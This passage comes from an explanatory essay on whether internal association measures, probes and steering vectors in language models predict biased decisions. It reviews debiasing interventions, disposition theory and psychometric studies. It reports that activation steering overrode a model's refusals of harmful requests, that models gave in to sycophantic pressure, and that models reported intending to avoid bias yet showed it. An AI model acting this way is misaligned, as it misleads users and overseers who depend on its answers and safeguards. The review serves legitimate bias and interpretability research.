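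Ying and colleagues explained nearly all the variation in how well probes carried over to new kinds of cases (R² = 0.98) by comparing each probe with one trained on the new kind of case. Their measure is a cosine similarity weighted by how the activations vary in the test data, which amounts to correlating the two probes' scores on the test texts. The ordinary cosine between the probes explained only 56% of the variation. The weighted measure helps researchers understand a failure, but it requires labelled examples of the new case, so they can't use it to predict failures on cases nobody has thought of.

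### Steering with changed prompts

Researchers initially hoped that one steering vector would control a behaviour in all contexts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this on multiple-choice questions about 40 behaviours, using two older models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They added a vector at different strengths and measured how much the model's preference shifted towards the target answer as the strength increased.

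For some behaviours, the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. This was partly because the effect often depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. The average effect can therefore look acceptable even when the vector is unreliable on individual questions.

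Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The effect of steering under these instructions correlated with its original effect at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The behaviours that were easiest to steer with the original prompt were therefore usually the easiest with the new prompts too, although steering worked less well on average. All the questions were still multiple-choice, so these results are evidence about rewording but provide little evidence about new tasks.

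According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the individual examples used to build the vector point in similar directions and the two groups of activations are clearly separate. A researcher can check both before steering to get some idea of whether the vector will be reliable.

However, similar directions do not guarantee similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used vectors meant to make models admit when a hint in the prompt had influenced their answer. In Gemma-3-12B, a vector built from one dataset worked on other datasets even though it pointed in a different direction from the vectors built from them. In Qwen-3.5-9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately similar, but steering with them had no effect.

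Steering vectors with strong effects on the original task may even be less stable than weaker ones. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared two ways of building these vectors from a model's attention blocks. The method that produced larger effects was less stable when the vectors came from French or multiple-choice prompts instead of open-ended English ones. Picking the vector with the largest effect on one format is therefore a poor way to find one that carries over to others.

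### Race directions in admissions and hiring

Experiments on race and gender involve decisions closer to those that association scores are supposed to predict. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models short profiles of university applicants and asked for a yes-or-no admission decision on each. Each profile listed grades, activities and recommendation letters, and used a name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White applicants.

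They looked for a *race subspace*, a set of directions that together carry information about race. To find it, they searched for directions along which swapping two applicants' activations would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. In Gemma 2B Instruct, the best subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and swapping it gave the expected decision up to 85% of the time. To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races.

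Their BiasScore measures how much the model's decisions depend on the name. For each profile of qualifications, the model makes four decisions, one for each group. The score is 100 times the standard deviation of those four decisions, averaged over all profiles. It is 0 if the name never matters and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections. Gemma's original score of 13.54 implies that the name affected the outcome for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

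Nguyen and Tan then took a subspace found on the admissions task and applied it to a hiring task, to admissions profiles in a bulleted list, and to profiles that stated the applicant's race:

| Setting | BiasScore before | After averaging the race subspace | After removing a random subspace | After averaging the whole layer | Change in acceptance rate from race averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
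| Original admissions task | 13.54 | 5.75 | 0.00 | 11.94 | +5.0 points |
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | 20.67 | +4.3 points |
| Bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | 15.19 | −37.2 points |
| Race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | 5.05 | +20.5 points |

The drop in BiasScore in every setting is misleading. On bulleted lists, the acceptance rate fell from about 41% to 4%, and when a model rejects nearly everyone, its acceptance rates can't differ much between races. Random removal scored zero on the original task for the same reason. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging everything in the layer worked about as well as averaging the race subspace, so the result is weak evidence about race in particular.

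Hiring is the one apparent success, but removing a random subspace also reduced the bias there by 46%, compared with 63% for race averaging. The comparison is not quite fair, because one operation removes values and the other averages them. When Nguyen and Tan removed the race subspace instead, the model rejected most applicants and the BiasScore rose to 12.22. In the other model, LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, neither intervention carried over usefully.

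Karvonen and Marks got much better results with a simpler method. In each layer, they computed one direction for race and one for gender from the difference between mean activations on prompts from an existing set of 116 synthetic decision scenarios, on subjects such as hiring and credit. They then gave real résumés to four larger models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3. As each model processed a résumé, they moved its activations' projections on the two directions to the midpoint, at every token and in every layer.

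The test prompts were also more realistic, with details such as a company's name and a description of its culture. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than about two percentage points. Adding a description of Meta widened Mistral's gap to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. After the edit, the gap was below 2.5 points in every model and setting, and usually below one.

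The edit also worked on a new cue. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap using directions built without any college information. College names also indicate prestige and region, so the reduction is useful evidence that race contributed to the gap.

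### Why one direction carried over better

Nguyen and Tan concluded that race representations are specific to the task, while Karvonen and Marks found that theirs carried over well. The results most likely differ because Karvonen and Marks used more varied prompts to find the directions. They used 116 scenarios, whereas Nguyen and Tan used a single template with different universities and applicants. Noël's results suggest that a direction built from one framing will contain a lot that is specific to that framing, and averaging over many framings should reduce this.

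The search method may also have caused some of the failures. Nguyen and Tan chose their subspace by its effect on the final yes or no, and edited it at the last token before the answer. With 500 dimensions, the subspace could have included part of the decision as well as race. Averaging it on a differently formatted prompt might then push the answer towards "no", as happened with the bulleted list. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions only from the difference between groups, so those directions were less likely to have this problem.

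Model size could also matter, since one study used models with two or three billion parameters and the other used models with 12 to 27 billion. The two studies also measured bias differently. If changing the name on 100 résumés won ten interviews for Black candidates and lost ten others, the gap in interview rates would be zero, even though the outcome changed for 20 résumés. The BiasScore would count those changes, but Karvonen and Marks's measure would miss them. Karvonen and Marks's edit may have removed the average advantage more completely than it removed the influence of names on individual decisions. Running both methods on the same models, with both measures, would show how much each difference contributes.

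Both studies tested only yes-or-no decisions about people. Even the more successful one does not show that the same directions would control how a model writes a reference letter or gives career advice.

### When adding race reduces bias

Removing information about race reduced bias in hiring, but in *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reduced bias on a different task by adding it. They tested behaviour with a prompted measure in which a model paired the words "black" and "white" with pleasant or unpleasant traits, guilt or innocence, and weapons or harmless objects. An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative option half the time.

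The chat version of Llama 3 70B did so 91% of the time, compared with 64% for the version without post-training, in which developers train a model to be helpful and safe. When the test used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the chat version did so only 38.5% of the time. When the prompt said that "black" and "white" were colours, the rate was 94%, close to the original result. Sun and colleagues concluded that the chat model treated the two words as colours in the original test, so its safety training on race had no effect.

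They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct by recording its activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white", then using these to replace the activations for the same words in the pairing test. The share of biased pairings fell from 97% to 71%. Replacing activations in early layers reduced the bias most, and replacing them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

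Fine-tuning the model to treat the words as racial terms worked better, lowering the figure to 42%. The effect also carried over to new tasks. In the best version, biased answers to questions about race from the bias benchmark BBQ fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. That version failed to answer in only 3.7% of cases, compared with about 17% for the other two fine-tuned versions. This evidence of transfer applies only to fine-tuning, which changed the model's weights, because Sun and colleagues tested the replaced activations only on word pairing.

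The same model could show both effects, because the two studies changed different things. Karvonen and Marks removed the difference between Black and White, so the model had less basis for treating two applicants differently. Sun and colleagues changed whether the model read the words as races or colours, which affected whether it recognised the pairing as a stereotype. A stronger internal representation of race therefore does not always indicate more biased behaviour, and may sometimes indicate less.

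Sun and colleagues' explanation may also account for an odd result from Bai and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had almost no bias on Black names but nearly the maximum on the words "black" and "white". If GPT-4 also read the words as colours, the high score would reflect colour symbolism more than associations with people. But this is a guess, because Sun and colleagues studied only Llama 3.

### What an intervention shows about normal behaviour

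Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding their preference direction to one task's description and subtracting it from the other's. The probability of choosing the first task went from about 1% at one extreme of steering to 99% at the other, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Across six other personas, the range was about 5% to 95% on average. Steering with the direction also affected behaviour other than task choice, overriding the model's refusals of harmful requests.

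This shows that the direction can control choices. Whether it also shows that the direction normally does so depends partly on how large the added change is compared with ordinary variation. Suppose an elite surname raises a model's projection on the wealth direction by 0.1, and a researcher finds that adding 10 along that direction raises the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, the surname's shift along the direction raises acceptance by only 0.2 percentage points, or not at all if changes that small have no effect.

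Large additions can also put a model into an abnormal state. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering between joy and anger changed the tone of the text so clearly that three blinded raters all agreed, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. That output is weak evidence about how the model writes an angry letter when asked.

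Steering strength is also hard to compare between models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models at similar nominal strengths. The score for happiness rose by 16 in one version of Llama-3.2 and by 7,591 in one version of Gemma-3. The paper attributes most of the variation to the shape of each model's activation space, so a larger increase does not mean a stronger representation of happiness.

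The apparent effect of steering can depend on how researchers score the answer. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) steered a model as it chose between numbered options with different amounts of pain and pleasure. At one point in the model, steering strength correlated with the probability of one option at 0.88 when the researchers counted only the digits 2 and 3, but at −0.23 when they used the probability over the whole vocabulary.

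A direction that predicts behaviour well may also differ from one that steers it well. Ying and colleagues found that steering along truth directions specific to one kind of statement made Llama more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. In Gilg and colleagues' study, the probe carried over best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. A high correlation at one layer therefore doesn't show where, or even whether, the model uses the information.

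To show that a direction normally contributes to a decision, researchers need to change activations along it by amounts that occur naturally, such as the difference between two real names. This should shrink the difference in decisions, while the model's other behaviour should stay about the same. Changing random directions should not have the same effect. Karvonen and Marks meet much of this standard. Their edit uses a midpoint between two real groups, and it reduced Mistral's 11-point gap by at least three-quarters. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. This is good evidence that the directions contributed to the gap in those prompts.

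But the same models had shown little bias with simpler prompts, and the names on the résumés signalled race just as clearly there. The decision gap depends on two quantities:

decision gap ≈ difference in projection × effect of the direction on this decision

This simplification assumes a single direction with a proportional effect, but it shows why forecasts can fail. An association score measures the first quantity. The second can change when someone adds a paragraph about the company, and an intervention on one task measures it only for that task. A researcher has to run the model on a new task to measure the second quantity there, and could then measure the decision gap directly by swapping the names.

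## When an association score is evidence of a latent disposition

People who use an association score to predict untested decisions from tested ones tend to assume that the model has a latent disposition, a lasting tendency that appears in many situations. A score can be stable for several reasons, only some of which support predictions about new situations, yet researchers often treat a stable score as evidence of a latent disposition.

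### Three readings of a stable score

Suppose a model always rates elite surnames about 60 points higher for status than common ones. One reading is that this gap only summarizes the model's answers so far. In that case, it is a good predictor of how the model will answer the same kind of question again, but not of anything else.

Another reading is that something in the model causes the answers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that psychologists who treat a score as measuring a hidden variable are committed to this *latent cause* reading, which requires that the variable exist and that differences in it produce differences in the score. Many useful numbers don't meet this condition. For example, researchers compute socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation, so a pay rise raises someone's status on the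 index, but the index didn't cause the pay rise. Borsboom and colleagues also warned that a statistical model of differences between people need not describe any process within one person. Similarly, a score could put eleven language models in a sensible order without matching any quantity inside any of them.

In the remaining reading, the cause is the *situation*. *The Bias of Crowds* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2017) proposed this for the IAT. People's scores change a lot between sessions, while regional averages hardly change and track regional inequalities fairly well. Payne and colleagues concluded that the test mostly measures which associations a person's surroundings bring to mind at that moment. *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (Connor and Evers, 2020) replied that ordinary measurement error would produce the same pattern. If every person has a stable bias and the test measures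 it badly, individual scores will vary between sessions, and averaging over thousands of people will remove the noise.

This dispute is hard to settle in people because nobody can put the same person in exactly the same situation twice, but researchers can easily repeat a situation with a language model. If a deviation under one wording of the prompt is noise, it should disappear when the researcher repeats that wording with new test items. In Noël's study of evaluation awareness, the trends that different framings produced were largely the same in both halves of the scoring texts. So at least for those directions, random error is a poor explanation of the deviations, and the situation is a better one.

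Authors sometimes move between these readings without noticing. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes measuring latent dispositions in AI systems and says that these dispositions generate a system's results, which is a causal claim. It also says that its constructs require only statistically detectable regularities across controlled contexts. Such regularities are enough to summarise a system's behaviour, but they don't show what causes it.

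### Traits, situations and averages

Personality psychologists had a similar argument about traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that trait scores seldom correlated above about 0.3 with people's behaviour in a particular situation. Someone who scored as honest on a questionnaire might still cheat in one kind of test but not another.

Seymour Epstein argued in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that psychologists had been trying to predict single acts, which are very noisy. When he averaged people's daily records over many days, the averages were far more consistent than the single days. Under the formula for averaging repeated tests, if any two behaviours correlate at 0.2, the averages of two separate sets of 20 behaviours should correlate at about 0.83.

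Epstein's argument helps much more with predicting an average than with predicting one decision. In the same example, the average of 20 behaviours correlates at 0.41 with a single new behaviour, and even an infinitely long record would raise that only to 0.45 (the square root of 0.2). A company that processes a million applications might reasonably care about the average, but this limit matters to an applicant, who cares about a single decision.

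Averaging is also useful only if the behaviours tend to go together. In the bias audits by Guey and colleagues, gender bias ran in opposite directions when models described people and when they chose job candidates, so an average over the two tasks would not describe the bias in either.

Mischel later developed a different view with Yuichi Shoda, that what is stable about a person is often a pattern of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". A child may be aggressive whenever a peer teases him but never when an adult tells him off. This pattern is a lasting fact about the child, but it is hard to infer from his average level of aggression. A language model could have a similar disposition, such as favouring elite surnames only when an application contains almost no other information.

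An association might be a weak guide even to a real trait. In a 2016 chapter, *De-Freuding Implicit Attitudes*, Edouard Machery argued that an attitude towards a group is a trait, a broad disposition to think, feel and act towards its members in certain ways. On his account, this disposition depends on several things, including beliefs, emotions, associations and self-control, and an indirect test measures only some of them. If a model's treatment of applicants similarly depends on its associations, how it interprets the evidence and its training against discrimination, an accurate score for the associations alone could still be a poor predictor of that treatment.

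### A strong association and no biased decision

The idea of a disposition is hardest to apply to a model that has a strong status association but shows almost no difference in its decisions, as several did in the Chilean surname study. Such a model may have a disposition to favour elite applicants that something is suppressing, or it may have no such disposition and have simply learned which surnames are elite.

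A standard philosophical example of the first possibility comes from Mark Johnston's *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992). A glass with packing material inside it would not break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile, because the packing only *masks* the disposition. An instruction to ignore names could mask a model's bias in the same way, and the bias would appear if a customer deleted the instruction.

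Safety training is harder to classify, because it changes the model's own weights. Sungho Choi has argued that nothing intrinsic to an object can mask its disposition. On his view, a glass whose own structure prevented it from breaking would not be fragile. Randolph Clarke (2008) and Lauren Ashwell (2010) argue that intrinsic masks are possible. A model that developers have successfully trained not to use surnames has therefore lost the disposition to use them on Choi's view, but may still have it on Clarke's.

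This disagreement matters less in practice than what would undo the training. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3's safety training on race had little effect when the model read "black" and "white" as colours. If the suppression fails on some ordinary inputs, users have to worry about those inputs whichever philosopher is right.

Something can also appear to have a disposition it lacks. David Lewis (1997) discussed a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam tears the dish apart whenever he hears the sound. The dish breaks when struck, but it isn't fragile. Philosophers call this a *mimic*. The instruction to speak for a traditional family business, from the invented example at the start, is also a mimic, because it would make an unbiased model look biased.

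Talk of masks can protect a claim from any evidence, since a believer can always say that the mask has not come off yet. The claim becomes testable only when the researcher says in advance what the mask is and how to remove it. The possibilities then make different predictions for a model that shows no gap between elite and common surnames on complete applications:

| Explanation | Nearly empty applications | Complete applications after removing the status direction | Complete applications after removing the safeguard |
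|---|---|---|---|
| An opposing tendency cancels the effect of status | Gap small while the two still balance | Common surnames favoured | Elite surnames favoured |
| A safeguard stops the model from using status | No gap while the safeguard works | No change | Elite surnames favoured |
| The model uses status only when it has little else | Elite surnames favoured | No change | No change |
| The model never uses status for such decisions | No gap | No change | No change |

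"Removing the safeguard" could mean deleting an instruction or testing the version of the model from before safety training. That version also differs in other ways, so a gap in its decisions would be suggestive but not conclusive. Every profile in the surname study contained relevant evidence, so its results fit all four rows.

If the third explanation is right, it is a little misleading to ask whether the model has the disposition at all. In *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008) proposed that an object has a disposition when it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. On this view, dispositions are a matter of degree and depend on which cases count. Suppose the model gives elite surnames 8 extra points on nearly empty applications and none on complete ones. The average advantage is 3.2 points at a firm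 where 40% of applications are nearly empty, and 0.4 points at a firm where 5% are. Both firms use the same model, and neither could work out its own average from the association score.

### Do scores carry over to a new conversation?

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, provide the most direct evidence on which behaviours stay the same when a conversation changes. They tested 11 models on four tasks. In a card game, the model chose how many cards to turn over, earning points but risking a loss. In the sycophancy test, it answered a moral dilemma, saw someone else's conflicting opinion and answered again. The honesty test compared the model's confidence in its factual answers at two points. The last task was a written version of the IAT covering six kinds of stereotype.

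The predictor in this study is a self-report questionnaire about intended behaviour, which each model answered before the task or in a separate conversation. The association test is one of the behaviours the questionnaire was meant to predict. The study therefore can't show whether association scores predict anything else, but it does show how changing the surrounding conversation affects the scores.

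Each questionnaire asked about one of two contrasting approaches to the task. Both versions were run under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and general instructions, which gives 54 observations per model. The correlations below are within models, pooled across the 11 models. The last column compares a model's behaviour in conversations with the questionnaire to its behaviour in matched conversations without it.

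| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Written IAT | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Sycophancy depended heavily on what came earlier in the conversation. With no questionnaire, the models gave in to the other opinion 55% of the time. They gave in 43% of the time after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and almost never after one about using independent judgement. Even a general personality questionnaire that didn't mention the task lowered the rate to 17%. An auditor who put a questionnaire and a sycophancy test in the same conversation could conclude that a model resists pressure when it usually doesn't.

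The scoring may have inflated the 0.98 for the IAT, which looks like strong evidence of a lasting disposition. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the figure to associations fixed in training. But their main outcome is how well the behaviour matches the approach in the questionnaire, which for the IAT was either sorting words without bias or answering quickly and intuitively. Suppose a model's bias is always 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores 0.1 for matching the unbiased approach and 0.9 for matching the intuitive one. Both kinds of conversation produce these same two values, so the correlation is 1 even though the bias never varied. If the consistency figures use this outcome, much of the 0.98 may come from the scoring.

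The negative correlation of −0.59 has the same weakness. If the model in this example agrees more with the unbiased approach than with the intuitive one, higher agreement will go with a poorer match even though its behaviour doesn't change. Kocielnik and colleagues also checked the raw amount of bias, comparing the two approaches under matched conditions, and found a correlation with a magnitude of only 0.16. They interpret the results to mean that models with stronger intentions to avoid bias produce more of it, as people sometimes do when they try hard to suppress a prejudice. The results better support the simpler conclusion that models say they will avoid bias and then show it anyway.

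The average level of bias doesn't have this problem, and it barely changed, from 0.91 on the paper's normalised scale without a personality questionnaire to 0.86 after one. The same questionnaires changed sycophancy a great deal, so this counts against the situation reading in one respect. However, the models took the same association test both times, so the result may not hold for other wordings of the test. The study also didn't examine whether the models with the most bias on the IAT treated people worst.

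Kocielnik and colleagues add that safety training may have masked the models' biases rather than reduced them. The training changed how the models described themselves, but it did not mask the bias in the philosophers' sense, because the bias showed in the test.

A self-report can also become more stable without predicting behaviour any better. When the researchers gave each model 30 character descriptions to play, its questionnaire answers became more consistent between conversations. But the descriptions did not produce a reliable relation between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models whose self-reports had failed to predict behaviour in a separate conversation.

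### Questionnaires about prejudice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared models' self-reports with behaviour that users might encounter. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Then they had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and White users, and give advice on moral dilemmas.

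The questionnaires passed several of the usual checks. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people did. Scores on different questionnaires also correlated in the directions theory predicts, for example at 0.47 between sexism and racism. But with 17 models, the approximate 95% interval for each of these correlations includes zero. The models were much less consistent when the answer options were reversed. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer to only 19% of the questions about sexism.

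The scores did not predict behaviour. Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, the correlations between scores and behaviour were weak or negative, and those for sexism and racism were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism but still filled its letters for women with words such as "warm" and "generous". Larger models within a family tended to score lower for racism but steer Black users more strongly towards poorer neighbourhoods.

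This is a serious result for anyone who relies on questionnaires, though the measure of sexism in letters has a flaw. Jung and colleagues counted words from published lists, and their list of "communal" (stereotypically female) words includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Because "her" is the counterpart of both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman will usually contain more "communal" words than an otherwise identical letter about a man. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how often they use pronouns. The housing measure doesn't have this problem, because it compares the neighbourhoods themselves.

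Other indirect tests can also disagree with questionnaires. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models play characters with known mental health problems, then assessed them with questionnaires and with indirect tasks such as describing inkblots. When the prompt encouraged the characters to make a good impression, the questionnaire scores shifted systematically but the indirect scores hardly did. After a series of counselling conversations, the indirect assessment of depression changed about ten times as much as the questionnaire score in one model. Anyone who claims that a model has a disposition has to explain such disagreements. Choosing the instrument with the more stable score doesn't help, because which instrument is more stable depends on what the researcher changes.

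### Asking more of an internal measure

An internal measure avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on what the model says about itself, but it still needs a link to behaviour. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four conditions for saying that a pattern in a model's activations represents a belief, and most of them can be adapted to associations.

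*Accuracy* requires the representation to be usually correct, at least where the model can be expected to know the truth. This criterion applies poorly to associations, because a model that accurately links nursing with women could make fair or unfair decisions.

*Coherence* requires that related representations be consistent with each other. If a direction ranks one surname as wealthier than another, it should not rank the second as wealthier when the question is about poverty. Researchers can check this with almost no extra work.

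*Uniformity* requires that the same representation works across different subjects. Truth directions that worked on history and logic but failed on sycophantic lies did not meet this requirement. A status direction derived from prompts about universities would also have to work on prompts about jobs, neighbourhoods and loans.

*Use* requires that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output, which researchers can test with interventions. This condition connects the score to the latent cause interpretation. Lin's workflow matches the evidence to the type of claim, and requires interventions only from researchers who treat a model as a working theory of the mind, not from those who just describe its behaviour. But saying that an association *explains* a model's decisions goes beyond description, even without a claim about human minds, and should also require interventions.

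This doesn't require calling an association a belief. A model could meet the adapted conditions for status without believing, in any sense, that people with elite surnames are better.

### Does the score mean the same thing in every model?

Comparing models brings in a further condition, *measurement invariance*. It means that models with the same underlying association get the same score, apart from noise. A simple model of a score shows what can go wrong:

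score = a + b × association + noise

Here a is the score a model would give with no association, and b is how strongly the association affects its answers. Suppose two models each have a 4-unit difference between their associations with elite and common surnames. If b is 10 in the first model, the gap between its scores is 40 points. If the second model has learned to give cautious, middling answers, its b might be 5 and its gap 20 points. A buyer would think the second model had half the association. Subtracting the score for common surnames removes a but doesn't correct for differences in b.

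Psychologists test for this in steps. *Configural* invariance means that the same items belong together in each group, *metric* invariance means that b is equal across groups, and *scalar* invariance means that a is equal as well. According to Lin, researchers can interpret a difference in average scores as a difference in the thing measured only after they establish scalar invariance, or its equivalent for answers on a rating scale. He says this applies to comparisons between models as much as to comparisons between models and people.

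The standard tests need many respondents in each group, and it isn't clear what would count as a respondent when the group is one language model. For this reason, Jung and colleagues did not use factor analysis, which finds which test items belong together, and they leave open what a proper sample of models would look like. Treating repeated runs as respondents mostly captures sampling noise, and using character descriptions makes the result depend on which characters the researcher picked.

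A researcher can partly check whether models use the rating scale in the same way by including reference items with an obvious status, such as "heir to a shipping fortune" and "seasonal farm worker", and comparing the gap between their scores in each model. If the gap is 80 points in one model and 40 in another, the second model probably compresses its answers, and dividing each model's surname scores by its reference gap would make them easier to compare. This works only if the models handle surnames and job descriptions in the same way. Refusals need separate treatment, because a model that declines to answer has not given a score of zero.

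### A study that could support the claim

A study that combined these requirements could test for a disposition. It would measure surname associations with at least two instruments, such as next-word probabilities and written answers, and use every surname in every framing. The model would make decisions in separate conversations, including on tasks that look nothing like the association test, such as scoring an application, writing a reference, giving career advice and choosing between two candidates. The study would run each of these tasks with full information and with almost none.

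With 40 surnames and ten framings, each instrument needs 400 prompts per model. The four decision tasks, each with two levels of information and ten profiles per surname, need another 3,200, so the total with two instruments is 4,000. For models with open weights, the researcher would also shift activations along the status direction by the amount that separates two real surnames, and compare the effect with that of shifts along random directions.

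The analysis has to keep differences between models apart from differences within them. Kocielnik and colleagues do this by splitting each score into the model's average and the deviation from that average:

decision = b₁ × (model's average score) + b₂ × (deviation from that average) + other effects

The two coefficients can differ a lot. In a card game, models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks on average (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), but changes in self-described neuroticism within a model did not predict risk-taking. This was one of eight combinations of trait and task, tested on only 11 models, so it may be a chance result. It still shows why an overall average would be hard to interpret.

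The number of models needed depends on the correlation that the study has to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the formula is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

For r = 0.3, arctanh(r) is 0.31, which gives the figure of about 85 models mentioned earlier. The existing comparisons used far fewer models and could reliably detect only large correlations. By the same formula, a study with 11 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.76, and a study with 16 models has the same chance of detecting one of about 0.65. Kocielnik and colleagues describe their comparison between models as underpowered.

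More prompts can't make up for a shortage of models. Lin uses the term pseudoreplication for treating thousands of answers from a few models as if each came from a separate participant. The 85 models also have to be independent, and many models are not. Developers release several sizes and versions trained on much the same text, and some train their models on other models' output. Suppose the 85 come from ten families, and family accounts for half of the variance in both the association scores and the decisions. A standard correction then divides the sample size by about 2.9, so the study has about as much statistical power as one with 30 independent models, which is enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 but not one of 0.3.

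Finding 85 models with separate origins that are all good enough to do the tasks would probably be much harder than paying for the prompts. At roughly the prices in the surname study, about $7 for some 8,000 prompts, 340,000 prompts would cost around $300, although long letters and interventions on open models would add to that.

To show that one model has a lasting disposition to favour elite surnames, a researcher needs to test it on many surnames, framings and tasks, but doesn't need a sample of 85 models. Results from four tasks support a conclusion only about those four tasks. Comparing models matters to a buyer who wants to use the score to choose one, or to a regulator who wants to set a limit on the score.

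Until someone has done this work, researchers should not name the score as if the result were known. Lin recommends naming a measure after the behaviour it records, and using the psychological term only after showing that the two are equivalent. By that rule, the 60 points in the example should be called a surname–status gap in written answers, and not "class prejudice" until evidence from the model's decisions supports that term.
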